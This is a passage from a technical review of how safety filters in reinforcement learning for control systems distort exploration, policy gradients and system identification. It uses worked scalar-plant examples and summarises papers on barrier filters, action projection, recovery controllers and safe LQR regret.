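If the policy keeps proposing more than this, as the one with a gain of 0.10 does near the limit, the state moves to x = 1 and stays there. The plant's motion is enough to identify a and b only until it settles, as after a change of set point. After that, the learner depends on the little noise that gets through the filter. This noise pushes the state slightly inside the limit, where the policy exceeds the cap by less, so on average somewhat more noise gets through than the 6.8% at x = 1.

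That policy could not stabilise the plant by itself, but a plant can also get stuck under a policy that could. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) studies a linear plant with a stabilising linear policy and one flat limit. While the filter is active, the plant follows a different linear law plus a constant. If that law's matrix is invertible and has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues, the plant has an unwanted equilibrium on the boundary that the filter enforces. If the matrix has any positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories run along the boundary forever while the state grows without bound. In a plant with one input, neither result depends on the policy's gain, so a learner cannot remove either problem by changing the gain.

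The equilibria in that setting are unstable, so a small disturbance moves the plant away from them, but a bounded safe set can also produce stable ones. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives an example with a point in a plane whose velocity the controller sets directly. The policy steers the point toward the origin, and the safe set is convex and contains no obstacles, but the filtered system has a stable equilibrium at (3, 3).

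The filter must be active at such an equilibrium, because otherwise the policy would move the plant towards its target. The noise-free action is therefore beyond the cap, and less than 34% of the noise perpendicular to the constraint surface gets through. Noise along the surface reaches the plant, but the filtered loop pulls the state back after each deviation, so the learner collects most of its data around one point unrelated to the task.

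If the safe set surrounds an obstacle, at least one unwanted equilibrium is unavoidable, and Chen and colleagues note that the best possible case is a single unstable equilibrium. For example, suppose a robot is directly behind a round pillar, with its target on the other side. The policy steers it toward the pillar and the filter cancels the motion. A barrier filter still passes sideways noise, which is enough to start the robot moving around the pillar. A backup controller that stops the robot would remove that noise and could leave the robot stuck.

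Chen and colleagues tune the policy's gain, the filter's weights and the slope of the barrier condition together. In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, this removed stable unwanted equilibria. The method requires an initial stabilising policy and computes its gradients from simulated trajectories of a linear plant. A learner with a poor model therefore could not rely on it early on, when it most needs varied data.

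### Chattering

Near a limit, a filter can also add variation through chattering, the rapid switching of the input as the filter turns on and off. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, trace one cause to points where the input has no immediate effect on the barrier function. At those points the filter does not restrict the input, even at the boundary.

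One simulation used a double integrator with position p and velocity s, a safe set p² + 2s² ≤ 1 and a policy that always proposes an acceleration of −1. At p = −1 and s = 0, the barrier condition does not contain the input, so the filter passes −1 and the plant starts to leave the safe set. As soon as the velocity is negative, the condition requires an acceleration of at least +0.5. That pushes the plant back, the filter stops intervening and the cycle repeats. Even with the input updated 10,000 times per second, the plant chattered and violated the limit. Two overlapping barrier functions, chosen so that at least one always responds to the input, prevented both.

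An input that alternated between −1 and +0.5 and held the plant roughly in place would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, far larger than that of typical exploration noise. But each step lasts only 0.0001 seconds, so no step would change the velocity by more than 0.0001, a change too small for many sensors to detect. The variation is also concentrated at high frequencies. If the input deviates from its average by equal and opposite amounts on successive steps, the learner can estimate the difference between the effects of the last two inputs but not the sum of those effects, which it needs to predict the response to a steady input.

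Chattering could even make the estimates drift if most of its power is at frequencies where an actuator's lag reverses the sign of the update. The faster sinusoid had this effect in the earlier double-lag example.

Engineers also try to eliminate chattering because it makes the motion jerky. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, say that predictive filters chatter because they usually minimise only the correction at the next step. Their filter minimises corrections over a longer horizon, and it reduced chattering by more than a factor of four in experiments with a small quadrotor.

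## How does a safety filter distort the policy gradient?

An actor-critic learner has to estimate its policy gradient from the exploration noise that remains after filtering. The estimate can be biased, zero or very noisy, depending on the algorithm and on whether the learner records the proposed action or the filtered one.

### One-sided noise in the critic's fit

The deterministic policy gradient is the product of two slopes: how much the action changes with each policy parameter, and how much the advantage changes with the action. To estimate the second slope, the learner fits a function of the deviation e from the policy's action to the resulting advantages. The usual fit relies on the noise being centred (zero mean) and isotropic (the same variance in every direction), as Gros and Zanon (2019) showed in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, but hard constraints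 can destroy both properties.

On the scalar plant at x = 1 under u = −0.7x, a deviation e changes the total cost by 0.59e + 2.99e², so the correct slope is 0.59. Suppose a filter caps the action at exactly −0.7 in this state, which lets only negative deviations through. The learner fits a straight line we to Q − V̂, where V̂ is its estimate of the cost-to-go. Least squares gives

w = (average of e(Q − V̂)) / (average of e²)

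With unfiltered Gaussian noise this is 0.59, because the curvature and any constant error in V̂ average out. With the filter, e has a mean of −0.40σ, a variance of 0.34σ² and a mean square of 0.50σ². If V̂ is the average cost of the executed actions, then for small noise

w ≈ 0.59 × 0.34 / 0.50 ≈ 0.40

The estimate is a third too low, and neither more data nor smaller noise will correct it. Errors in V̂ make the bias worse. With σ = 0.01, if V̂ is too low by a further 0.01, w shifts by −0.80 and changes sign.

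Unequal variance causes a separate error when there are several inputs. Suppose a policy parameter θ raises two inputs equally, and the cost rises by 3 per unit of the first input and falls by 2 per unit of the second. Raising θ therefore raises the cost at a rate of 1. The standard fit for this policy has one weight per policy parameter, so here it is w(e₁ + e₂), and the gradient estimate is 2w. If the filter leaves 34% of the noise variance in the first input and all of it in the second, then even after centring the noise

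2w = 2 × (0.34 × 3 − 1 × 2) / (0.34 + 1) ≈ −1.5

The learner would raise θ, and the cost with it. The fit gives too little weight to the input that the filter restricts.

### Correcting the fit

Gros and Zanon's remedy is to replace e in the fit with M(e − c), where the vector c and the matrix M can depend on the state. They prove that the gradient estimate becomes exact as the noise shrinks if

(mean of executed noise − c) / σ² → 0

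M × (covariance of executed noise) / σ² → I

where σ² is the noise variance the designer chose. The vector c removes the shift in the mean, and M compensates for the unequal variances. For centred, isotropic noise, c = 0 and M = I recover the usual method. In the two-input example, M multiplies e₁ by 1/0.34, and the estimate returns to 1.

The learner needs c and M at every step. Gros and Zanon use a predictive controller as the policy, which chooses each action by solving a constrained optimisation problem. They add a random linear term to that problem's objective, so every exploratory action still satisfies the constraints. They also relax the problem by a small amount τ, which rounds off the corner where the action meets a limit. The action then varies smoothly with the noise, and its derivatives give c and M without repeated sampling. The controller must solve the problem twice per step,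 once with the noise and once without.

For a single cap on one input, the relaxed action u and the desired action p satisfy

(p − u)(cap − u) = τ

With τ = 0.01 and p at the cap, u is 0.1 below the cap, and a small change in p changes u by half as much. When p is 0.5 above the cap, the change in u is less than 4% of the change in p. The correction can still remove the bias by recovering the slope from such small changes, but it increases the variance, so it needs about 780 times as many samples for the same precision.

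Without the relaxation, an active constraint removes all noise perpendicular to its surface. Gros and Zanon prove that the gradient can still be correct if learning changes only the predictive controller's cost function, because such changes can't move the action off the active constraint. If learning also changes the controller's model or constraints, the action can move in the direction that has no noise, and the gradient in that direction can be wrong. They recommend keeping τ above zero in that case. In their simulation of a stable plant with two states, the cost fell over successive updates and the state stayed within its limit. They did not establish how much error leaving out c and M would cause.

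### Leaving room for symmetric noise

Kordabad, Esfahani and Gros (2021), in *Bias Correction in Deterministic Policy Gradient Using Robust MPC*, change the policy instead of the fit. Their predictive controller stays far enough from its constraints that the action can deviate by up to η in any direction without violating them. For example, if the only constraint is a cap on one input, the controller keeps its action at least η below the cap. The exploration noise then needs almost no filtering and remains centred and isotropic.

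A fixed margin can be impossible to maintain. One of their examples has the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the constraint x² + 5u² ≤ 1. At x = 1 the only permitted action is zero, so no noise can be added. The controller therefore sets the margin η at each step, up to a maximum, and the critic's fit accounts for the changes in η.

The margin comes from a linear approximation of the constraints, so a few actions can still fall outside them. A final projection moves these to the nearest permitted action. Kordabad and colleagues prove that this correction is at most proportional to η². As the maximum η goes to zero, the correction therefore becomes negligible compared with the noise, and the gradient estimate becomes exact.

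They also simulated a plant with one state where the learner adjusted the action's upper limit. The ordinary predictive controller gave visibly biased gradients, while the robust one's were close to the true values. They caution that the bias did not necessarily cause a large loss of performance in this example. The margin also has a drawback if the best operating point is on the limit, because the plant has to run slightly below it for as long as exploration continues.

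### Action aliasing

A correct gradient can still be useless when the filter is active. At x = 1, the scalar plant's policy with a gain of 0.10 proposes −0.1, but the filter caps the action at −0.2. For simplicity, assume u = −0.7x from the next step on. Every proposal above −0.2 is then executed as −0.2 and leads to a total cost of 3.03. A small change in the proposal therefore doesn't change the cost, so the gradient is zero, even though an action of −0.8 would reduce the total cost to 1.96.

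Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They study filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposal, where the set of safe actions is convex. All the unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to a flat boundary lead to the same executed action, so they have the same next state and reward distributions. At a corner, all the proposals in a wedge lead to the same executed action.

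There are two ways to include such a filter in the learning problem:

- If it counts as part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from data. An accurate critic is flat across all proposals that lead to the same executed action.
- If it counts as part of the policy, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the learner multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's derivative.

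In the scalar example, a critic of executed actions has a slope of 3.6 at −0.2, which correctly indicates that a lower action would reduce the cost. But the filter's derivative is zero, so the product of the two is zero. With several inputs and one active limit, the derivative is the matrix I − nnᵀ, where n is perpendicular to the limit. This matrix is rank-deficient, so it removes the component of the gradient along n and keeps the others. At a corner with several active limits, the filter removes several components. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, the policy became stuck at such a corner.

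The optimal value function is provably the same under both approaches, and so are the updates for algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a random policy and a critic that estimates only the value of each state. The choice matters for deterministic policies with a critic that evaluates actions. A neural critic of the filtered environment is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave a useful slope, whereas the filter's derivative always removes the perpendicular component exactly.

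### Penalties for being corrected

Designers often restore a nonzero gradient by penalizing the policy in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the scalar example, the proposal exceeds the cap by 0.1, so a weight of one gives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. Its slope with respect to the proposed action is 0.2, so minimizing the penalty moves the proposal down towards the cap.

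When the filter is part of the environment, designers add the penalty to the reward, and the critic learns to predict future penalties too. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing component of the gradient, so designers add a penalty directly to the policy's loss. This term covers only the current action, and its gradient falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set, so it can't move a proposed action into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties as a function of the proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the filter's derivative and can move the policy into the interior.

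The experiments tested these remedies on two balancing tasks (a pendulum and a quadrotor), a navigation task with obstacles, and the energy management of a building with a battery and heat pump. The table shows mean returns for TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better, and each remedy's entry is its best result from four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
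|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, where several runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalised environment version in Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, but training took 3 to 12 times as long because the learner had to differentiate the filter. Each result comes from seven training runs, which varied widely. For example, the quadrotor's result of −66.3 had a standard deviation of 16.8. Choosing the best of four weights afterwards also favours the remedies.

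A badly chosen penalty can do more harm than aliasing. With the filter in the environment, a penalty weight of 2 eliminated corrections on the pendulum but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task with A2C, a weight of 1 increased the average number of corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. A2C benefited most on the pendulum, where its return rose from −177 to −24.6 with a reward penalty and to −7.1 with the extra loss.

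In principle, a deterministic policy can avoid every penalty without changing the plant's behaviour by proposing the action the filter would execute anyway. A noisy policy with its mean at the cap still proposes some actions beyond it, so with a penalty weight of one, it incurs an average penalty of σ²/2 per step. This penalty pushes the mean further inside the cap, even when the best action is at the cap.

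### Crediting the right action

A learner can also go wrong by recording the wrong action. The correct record depends on what it is estimating:

| What the learner estimates | Action to use | Next action in the critic's target |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Executed | None |
| Critic of the plant itself | Executed | Policy's next proposal after filtering |
| Critic of the plant with its filter | Proposed | Policy's next proposal, unfiltered |
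| Likelihood-ratio policy gradient | Proposed, in log π(u\|x) | None |

Both critics can learn off-policy, from data that an earlier policy produced, but it is an error to mix them. In the scalar example, proposals of −0.1 and +1 both have a cost of 3.03 with the filter, but without it their costs are 3.41 and 11.6. A learner that stores proposed actions and uses the resulting critic for the unfiltered plant would greatly underestimate the cost of +1. A learner that stores executed actions but evaluates unfiltered proposals relies on the critic to extrapolate to actions the plant never received.

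The likelihood-ratio method, which A2C uses, multiplies each advantage by the score, the gradient of log π(u|x), where u must be the action the policy drew. Gros and Zanon explain in the first part of their 2019 work, on random policies, that restricting a policy to a safe set can make its density difficult to sample and evaluate. For example, the probability that collects at the boundary has no ordinary density. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this problem by using a 2020 result that the score of the proposed action, multiplied by the advantage of the executed action, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the filtered policy's return.

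Suppose the scalar policy adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to its mean of −0.1. The correct gradient of the cost with respect to that mean is 0.52. A learner that computes the Gaussian score from the executed action instead of the proposed one gets 0.22, even with a perfect baseline. If its baseline V̂ is also too low by 0.1, about 3% of the cost, the error adds −1.08 to the estimate and reverses its sign, because the score of the executed action averages −10.8. The score of the proposed action averages zero, so the same baseline error causes no bias.

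The filter can be treated as part of the environment only if its output depends solely on the observed state, the proposed action and random variation with a fixed distribution. A predictive filter that stores a backup plan breaks this condition unless the observed state includes the plan. A filter that updates its model during training also changes the environment, which can make earlier training data misleading. The filter must also stay in place after training, because the policy will have learned to rely on it.

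### Recovery controllers that take over

Some systems hand control to a recovery controller for many steps. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and switch to a fixed recovery controller whenever they leave a designated safe region. The data then include the recovery controller's actions, which an ordinary PPO update treats as the policy's own.

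If the scalar plant's recovery controller executes −1.2 at x = 1, where the learner's policy has a mean of −0.1 and σ = 0.1, the score of that action is −110. The policy's own actions have scores of magnitude around 10, so a single recovery step could dominate the update even though its action did not come from the policy.

Importance sampling, a common way to correct for data from another policy, multiplies each step by the ratio of the two policies' probability densities. A deterministic recovery controller has no density, so the ratio is undefined. If the controller added Gaussian noise with the same σ, the ratio at its mean action would be about e^(−60), effectively zero, but on rare actions it would be enormous.

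Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the ratio by going back to the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product of the plant's transition probabilities and the two controllers' action probabilities. The recovery controller's probabilities don't depend on the policy parameters θ, so they disappear when the learner differentiates the logarithm of that product. The gradient is the average of

(sum of ∇ log π(u|x) over steps inside the safe region) × (return of the whole trajectory)

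The method masks the recovery steps' scores but keeps their rewards, so that the gradient accounts for the consequences of putting the robot into a state that needs recovery. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for the return of the policy and recovery controller together, which is the relevant quantity if the recovery controller remains available after training. Daneshmand and colleagues also bound the difference between this return and the policy's return on its own, and enlarge the safe region during training to reduce that difference.

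The theorem requires the state alone to determine when the recovery controller takes over. Model predictive shielding doesn't meet this condition, because it switches to the backup controller when it rejects the policy's proposed action. The learner needs to keep the rejected action's score, because that action caused the switch. If the learner masked those steps, the remaining scores would no longer average zero.

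Daneshmand and colleagues describe an earlier method that records recovery steps with the action the policy proposed instead of the one the recovery controller took. They accept this for off-policy Q-learning but warn that it biases on-policy updates. That warning seems too broad for a plain policy gradient. When the recovery controller ignores an action sampled from the current policy, that action's score (the gradient of its log-probability) averages zero and is unrelated to the outcome, so it adds variance but no bias. This argument doesn't fully apply to PPO, because PPO reuses data for several updates and limits the size of each one.

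Besides masking the gradient, the complete method trains the policy to imitate the actions taken in successful recoveries. When the plant and recovery controller are deterministic, it also directly calculates the value of states that trigger recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method in simulation with ten random seeds per robot. Compared with standard PPO, it reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 43 on Ant (a four-legged robot) and 21 on the Unitree Go1 quadruped. Its final reward was at least as high as PPO's in every case.

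Much of the reduction in falls presumably comes from having a recovery controller at all. The Ant results are better evidence for the mask, because 8.7% of recoveries there ended in a fall. The full method reached the success threshold with all ten seeds, a version without the mask reached it with two, and the five main baselines never reached it. Importance sampling with a limit on the ratios lost 40% of the reward on Ant. All the tests assumed a recovery controller was already available, so they don't count any falls that training one might cause.

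### Blending the two actions

Switching also makes the executed action jump at the edge of the safe region. A designer can smooth the change by executing

u = (1 − λ(x)) × proposed action + λ(x) × safe action

where λ rises from 0 well inside the limits to 1 where only the safe controller can be trusted. The derivative with respect to the proposal is 1 − λ, so the gradient fades gradually instead of dropping to zero. If λ is below 1, a Gaussian policy also still has a Gaussian distribution after blending, which gives the executed action a usable density.

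Blending does not by itself make an action safe. At x = 1, suppose proposals can be as high as 1, the safe action is −1.2 and the cap is −0.2. For the blend to be safe whatever the policy proposes, λ must satisfy

(1 − λ) × 1 − 1.2λ ≤ −0.2

so λ has to be at least 0.55. This reduces the gradient to 45% and the noise variance to about 21%, even for proposals that were already safe. With several inputs, it also shrinks the noise in directions that don't affect the limit. Choosing the smallest safe λ separately for each proposal would avoid this loss, but all unsafe proposals on the scalar plant would again execute −0.2, and the aliasing would return.

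### Instability and slow learning

Bias is the most dangerous of these errors because it can push the policy the wrong way at every update, and more data won't help. In the scalar example with the executed action in the score, the baseline error raises the policy's mean further above the cap. When the mean is two standard deviations above the cap, the same baseline error adds about −2.0 to the estimate, while the correct gradient is less than 0.1. The drift therefore speeds up until the critic corrects its baseline. The filter keeps the executed actions close to −0.2 throughout, so the cost hardly changes and doesn't reveal the drift.

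A zero gradient doesn't hold the policy in place. A neural policy shares its parameters across states, so updates for other states can change its proposals here. If these changes were random, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the proposal would typically be about 1 away from where it started after 10,000 updates. The policy would then have to move a long way back before its proposals affected the action applied, and it would be much more dangerous if someone removed the filter.

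High variance mainly slows learning. For the scalar policy with Gaussian noise and a mean of −0.1, the filter reduces the gradient from about 4.2 to 0.52. If unrelated randomness dominates the measured costs, the learner then needs about 65 times as many samples as it would without the filter to estimate the gradient with the same relative precision. This noise can also destabilise the updates if the learner keeps its usual step size. When the measured costs have a standard deviation of 1, the gradient estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 10. A step size of 0.01 would then typically move the policy's mean by 0.1 per update, as far as the exploration noise typically moves the action.

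## Does filtering always starve the learner?

Filtering does not always leave a learner short of data. If the designer adds exploration noise after the safety calculation, the noise reaches the plant unfiltered. A filter that frequently intervenes also changes how the input depends on the state, which can take the place of exploration noise. A learner that will always run with its filter may not need data about the blocked actions.

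### Noise added after the safe policy

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies*, studied a linear plant whose input is

u(t) = (action of a safe policy) + e(t)

The policy can be nonlinear, change over time and depend on the whole history, so it could include a barrier filter, a predictive controller or a switch to a backup controller. The theorem requires the states and inputs to stay within a fixed bound. The exploration noise e and the process noise must also be bounded, independent from step to step and present in every direction. Least squares then estimates the plant with an error of order

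√(n + m) / (σ√T)

for n states, m inputs, T steps and small exploration noise with standard deviation σ. Quadrupling the data or doubling the noise halves the error. Earlier work had found the same rate for linear policies, so in this setting a nonlinear safe policy does not slow the rate of learning.

The proof shows that, whatever happened before, the regressor (x, u) has at least a fixed probability of having a sizeable component in any given direction. For directions that mostly involve the state, the process noise provides that component. For the others, the exploration noise e provides it, because the policy chooses its action before e is drawn and so cannot cancel it. Suppose e is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Whatever the rest of the component is, one of the two signs pushes it further from zero, so at least half the time the component is at least as large in size as the noise's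 contribution.

This argument relies on the plant being linear. Li and colleagues contrast it with an earlier analysis of plants with known nonlinear features, where independent random noise was not enough to learn the parameters efficiently.

The theorem is also useful only for its rate, because the constants in its proof are very loose. Li and colleagues tested a scalar plant with uniform process noise between −1 and 1, and states and inputs limited to ±10. With exploration noise of ±1, the constants guarantee an error below 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁶ steps. About 33 steps should give b a standard error of 0.1, according to the ordinary least-squares formula.

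### Noise added before the filter

In most of the earlier examples, the noise entered before the filter:

u(t) = filter(policy's action + e(t))

The theorem does not cover this arrangement, because the filter corrects the action after the noise is added and can cancel that noise. A designer could split the executed action into its average for the current state and a random remainder, but the remainder's size would depend on the state. If a learner were confined to states where the noise-free action is one σ beyond the cap, Gaussian noise would give errors about 3.8 times larger than without the filter. Two-valued noise would give the learner no information in those states.

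How much information the learner loses therefore depends on how often the plant visits states where the filter removes the noise. If the filter is inactive on half the steps, about half the information from the noise remains, so the learner needs roughly twice as much data. This loss is modest on a linear plant, because data from the interior of the safe set also apply at its edge.

Adding the noise after the policy has a different drawback. No later step corrects the noise, so the policy must leave room for it. Li and colleagues use robust model predictive control, which plans a path and keeps a tube around it within the limits. The tube contains every deviation that disturbances and model errors could cause, and they widen it to include the exploration noise. On the scalar plant under a gain of 0.7, noise of up to 0.1 can accumulate to a deviation of 0.2, so the planned path must stay 0.2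 further inside the limit.

The experiment used a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, with 15 runs of each setting. The controller was given only the ranges 1 to 1.2 for a and 0.9 to 1.1 for b. The estimation error fell as data accumulated and tended to be smaller with stronger noise, while the states and inputs stayed within their limits. But if the noise was too strong, the controller could no longer find a plan that left enough room for it.

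The same controller learned more accurately when tracking the target 8 sin(t/100) than when regulating the state to zero, because the moving target pushed the plant towards its limits and so varied the data. The theorem does not account for this benefit, because it has to hold for every policy that stays within the bound, including uninformative ones. For the same reason, its error bound grows with the allowed range of states and inputs. The theorem also assumes process noise of a fixed minimum size, and no controller can keep the state within a range smaller than that noise. This helps explain the apparent conflict between the error bound and the earlier result that a tighter limit leaves less information.

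### How a limit can provide variation

If a controller adds no exploration noise and always applies u = −kx, the data cannot separate a from b. One remedy is to run the plant under a second gain. A safety limit can have a similar effect, because the controller follows one rule when the limit is inactive and another when it binds.

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed this effect for plants with one state and one input. Gaussian process noise can push the state past any fixed limit, so they limit the expected next state, ax + bu, instead. For a symmetric limit L, a truncated linear controller with gain K applies

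- u = −Kx, if this keeps the expected next state between −L and L
- u = (L − ax)/b, if −Kx would put it above L
- u = (−L − ax)/b, if −Kx would put it below −L.

In other words, it is a linear controller with a filter that makes the smallest necessary correction.

This class contains much better controllers than the safe linear ones. With Gaussian noise, the state can take any value, so the only linear controller that always satisfies the limit is the deadbeat one, which has a gain of 1.2 on the scalar plant. With unit process noise and unit cost weights, its average cost is 2.44 per step. A truncated controller with a gain of 0.79 and L = 0.5 has an average cost of about 2.01, close to the 1.95 of the best controller without a limit.

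The truncated controller's data are also more informative. When the limit is inactive, u = −0.79x, so 0.79x + u is zero and the learner cannot use the data to distinguish the models on one line. When the upper limit binds, u = 0.5 − 1.2x, so 0.79x + u is nonzero, and the learner can tell those models apart by combining data from both rules.

The table shows how much this helps on the scalar plant with unit process noise, a gain of 0.79 and a filter that knows the true a and b. The last column gives the variance of independent exploration noise that a learner without a limit would need to estimate b equally well.

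| Limit on the expected next state | Steps on which the limit binds | Equivalent exploration variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| ±1 | 2.5% | 0.0010 |
| ±0.5 | 25% | 0.0083 |
| ±0.25 | 55% | 0.0079 |
| ±0.1 | 81% | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

A limit that never binds adds no excitation, and neither does a limit of zero, which binds at every step and leaves only u = −1.2x. With a limit between these extremes, the controller keeps switching between rules, and the switching adds excitation. At ±0.5, it adds more than twice the exploration variance of 0.003 that minimised regret over 10,000 steps in the earlier calculation. If the designer also added noise with that variance before the filter, the filter would remove about a quarter of it, or 0.0008, but the switching would contribute 0.0083, so the filtered learner would have more information about b than the unfiltered one.

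The filter contributes only if the process noise is large enough to carry the state to where the limit binds, which for L = 0.5 is beyond x = ±1.22. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the state would almost never go that far and the filter would contribute almost nothing.

The benefit is more fragile when a policy always pushes against the same limit. If the upper limit of 0.5 binds at every step, the input is always u = 0.5 − 1.2x. For a learner that knows the plant has no constant term, these data are as informative as exploration noise with a variance of 0.2. If the learner must also estimate a constant disturbance, it cannot separate a from b using these data, because the input is an exact linear combination of the state and a constant.

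### Which learners can use this variation

The benefit depends on a and b being the same in every state, because without exploration noise the truncated controller still takes only one action in each state. A model learner can combine data from different states, but a policy gradient has to compare actions in the same state, which the switching doesn't make possible. If an input's effect changes near the limit, as in the earlier braking example, a linear model fitted to the combined data would also be wrong.

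With several inputs, a filter that executes the closest safe action changes the proposed action only along n, the direction perpendicular to the limit. The input along n therefore alternates between two rules, while the other components still follow the linear policy. Those components need exploration noise, which the filter leaves in place. So for a linear plant with enough process noise, the filter removes exploration noise in the same direction that it adds variation. A filter that switches to a backup controller replaces the whole action, so it can vary more components.

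### Regret when the controller must stay safe

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in a companion paper with the same main title, call the variation from enforcing a limit "free exploration". Their algorithm measures its own uncertainty with

ε = B √( max(M₁₁, M₂₂) / (M₁₁M₂₂ − M₁₂²) )

where M is the information matrix of all the data so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and B grows only logarithmically. The denominator is the determinant of M, which stays close to zero if u is always the same multiple of x. For a matrix of this size, ε is within a factor of √2 of B divided by the square root of M's smallest eigenvalue. The algorithm thus tracks almost exactly the quantity that defines persistent excitation.

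To stay safe, the algorithm computes at each step the range of inputs that would respect the limit for every model within ε of the estimate, and it clips the controller's action to that range. Model errors add more cost here than in ordinary LQR, where there is no limit and the extra cost of certainty equivalence is only proportional to ε². This is because the algorithm has to keep a distance proportional to ε from the limit, which makes the extra cost proportional to ε too in Schiffer and Janson's analysis.

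If the learner explores for T^(2/3) steps and gets no further information, its error is about T^(−1/3) and the extra cost over T steps is of order T^(2/3), the same rate as in the earlier results for LQR with safety limits. With unit constants and T = 10,000, exploration and estimation error each add about 460 to the cost. If the safety limit binds on a constant fraction of steps, the error falls as 1/√t without further noise, and the extra cost adds up to 2√T, or 200. The exploration phase can then be as short as √T, or 100 steps.

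The 2024 paper proves a regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the process noise is large enough. In effect, the noise must have a fixed chance of carrying the state from the lower limit to where the upper limit binds. On the scalar plant with L = 0.5 and Gaussian noise, the noise has to add at least 1.72 in one step, which happens with a probability of about 4%.

The 2025 paper removes this condition for truncated linear controllers by treating small and large noise separately. After exploring for about √T steps, the algorithm has an estimate with an error of about T^(−1/4), which it uses to decide which case applies. If the noise is small, it uses the ordinary LQR controller and corrects it when necessary, on at most a share of about T^(−1/4) of the steps. Each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the control cost. For T = 10,000, with all constants set to 1, corrections on 10%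 of the steps add 0.1 each, or 100 in total. If the noise is large, the algorithm uses a truncated controller, redesigns it at intervals that double in length, and relies on the limit for exploration.

Both cases give regret of order √T relative to the best truncated controller. No algorithm can do better in general, because ordinary LQR is the special case in which the limit never binds. A safety limit therefore doesn't have to worsen the growth rate of regret.

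Even with "free exploration," the algorithm adds noise of ±1/log T (about ±0.11 for T = 10,000) to the action of a known safe controller during the first phase. For every plant the designer considers possible, that controller must keep the expected next state far enough inside the limits to leave room for the noise. The designer must also know T in advance.

The proofs cover only systems with one state and one input. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether √T regret is possible for all noise distributions in higher dimensions, where a single input may be unable to bring the state back within the limits in one step. They expect their weaker T^(2/3) result to extend to higher dimensions.

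### Filters that allow every safe action

A learner can also have less information about the plant and still find the best policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for what they call a perfect, or least-restrictive, filter. Such a filter uses the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the plant safe forever. It passes every action certain to keep the next state in this set and replaces every other action with one that does.

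When the scalar plant's actuator is limited to ±0.1, its largest safe set is ±0.5. At x = 0.45 the next state is 0.54 + u, so the perfect filter passes every action from −0.1 to −0.04. A barrier filter with η = 0.5, built for the same set, allows actions only up to −0.065, so it rejects safe actions between −0.065 and −0.04. A filter that switches to a backup controller instead of choosing the closest safe action can also be perfect, provided it never rejects a safe action.

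The theorem has three parts:

- Every trajectory during training stays in the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with a fixed plant and bounded rewards also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
- If the learned policy is within some margin of the best return in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter is within that margin of the best safe policy.

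The third part holds because the learner has the same choices in both problems. The filter leaves any safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still use the best one. Any policy also becomes safe once it runs through the filter, so the learner can't appear to do better than the best safe policy.

This argument fails if the filter is too strict. Suppose the scalar plant's reward equals its state x, as when a machine is rewarded for running faster. The best safe policy moves the state to 0.5 and holds it there. If the designer builds the filter for a limit of 0.4, the reward can never exceed 0.4 per step, a loss of 20% that further training cannot recover. Oh and colleagues describe their result as applying to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but their theorem assumes a perfect filter and does not bound the loss from a stricter one.

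### What the theorem leaves open

Even the most permissive safety filter can remove all variation in the executed actions. At x = 0.5, only −0.1 keeps the scalar plant safe, so the filter executes −0.1 for every proposal. At x = 0.45, actions spread evenly over the actuator's range have a standard deviation of 0.058, compared with 0.017 for actions spread evenly over the range the filter allows. The learner therefore gets very little data about the input's effect in the states where the best policy for this reward would operate.

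The theorem permits this because the learner only needs to find which proposals lead to high returns, and it can do that without estimating a and b. All the proposals that the filter replaces with the same action lead to the same return. A policy can therefore be optimal in the filtered environment even if its data are useless for predicting how the plant would respond to the blocked actions. This does not reduce the return as long as the plant, the reward and the filter stay the same, which the theorem also assumes.

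In the theorem, exploration is a property of the learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues note that the return approaches the best safe return as the algorithm's error in the filtered environment goes to zero, for instance through sufficient exploration of states and actions and suitable step sizes. The actions in the filtered environment are the ones the learner proposes. A learner can therefore explore actions sufficiently at x = 0.5 by trying every proposal many times, even though the plant receives the same action each time.

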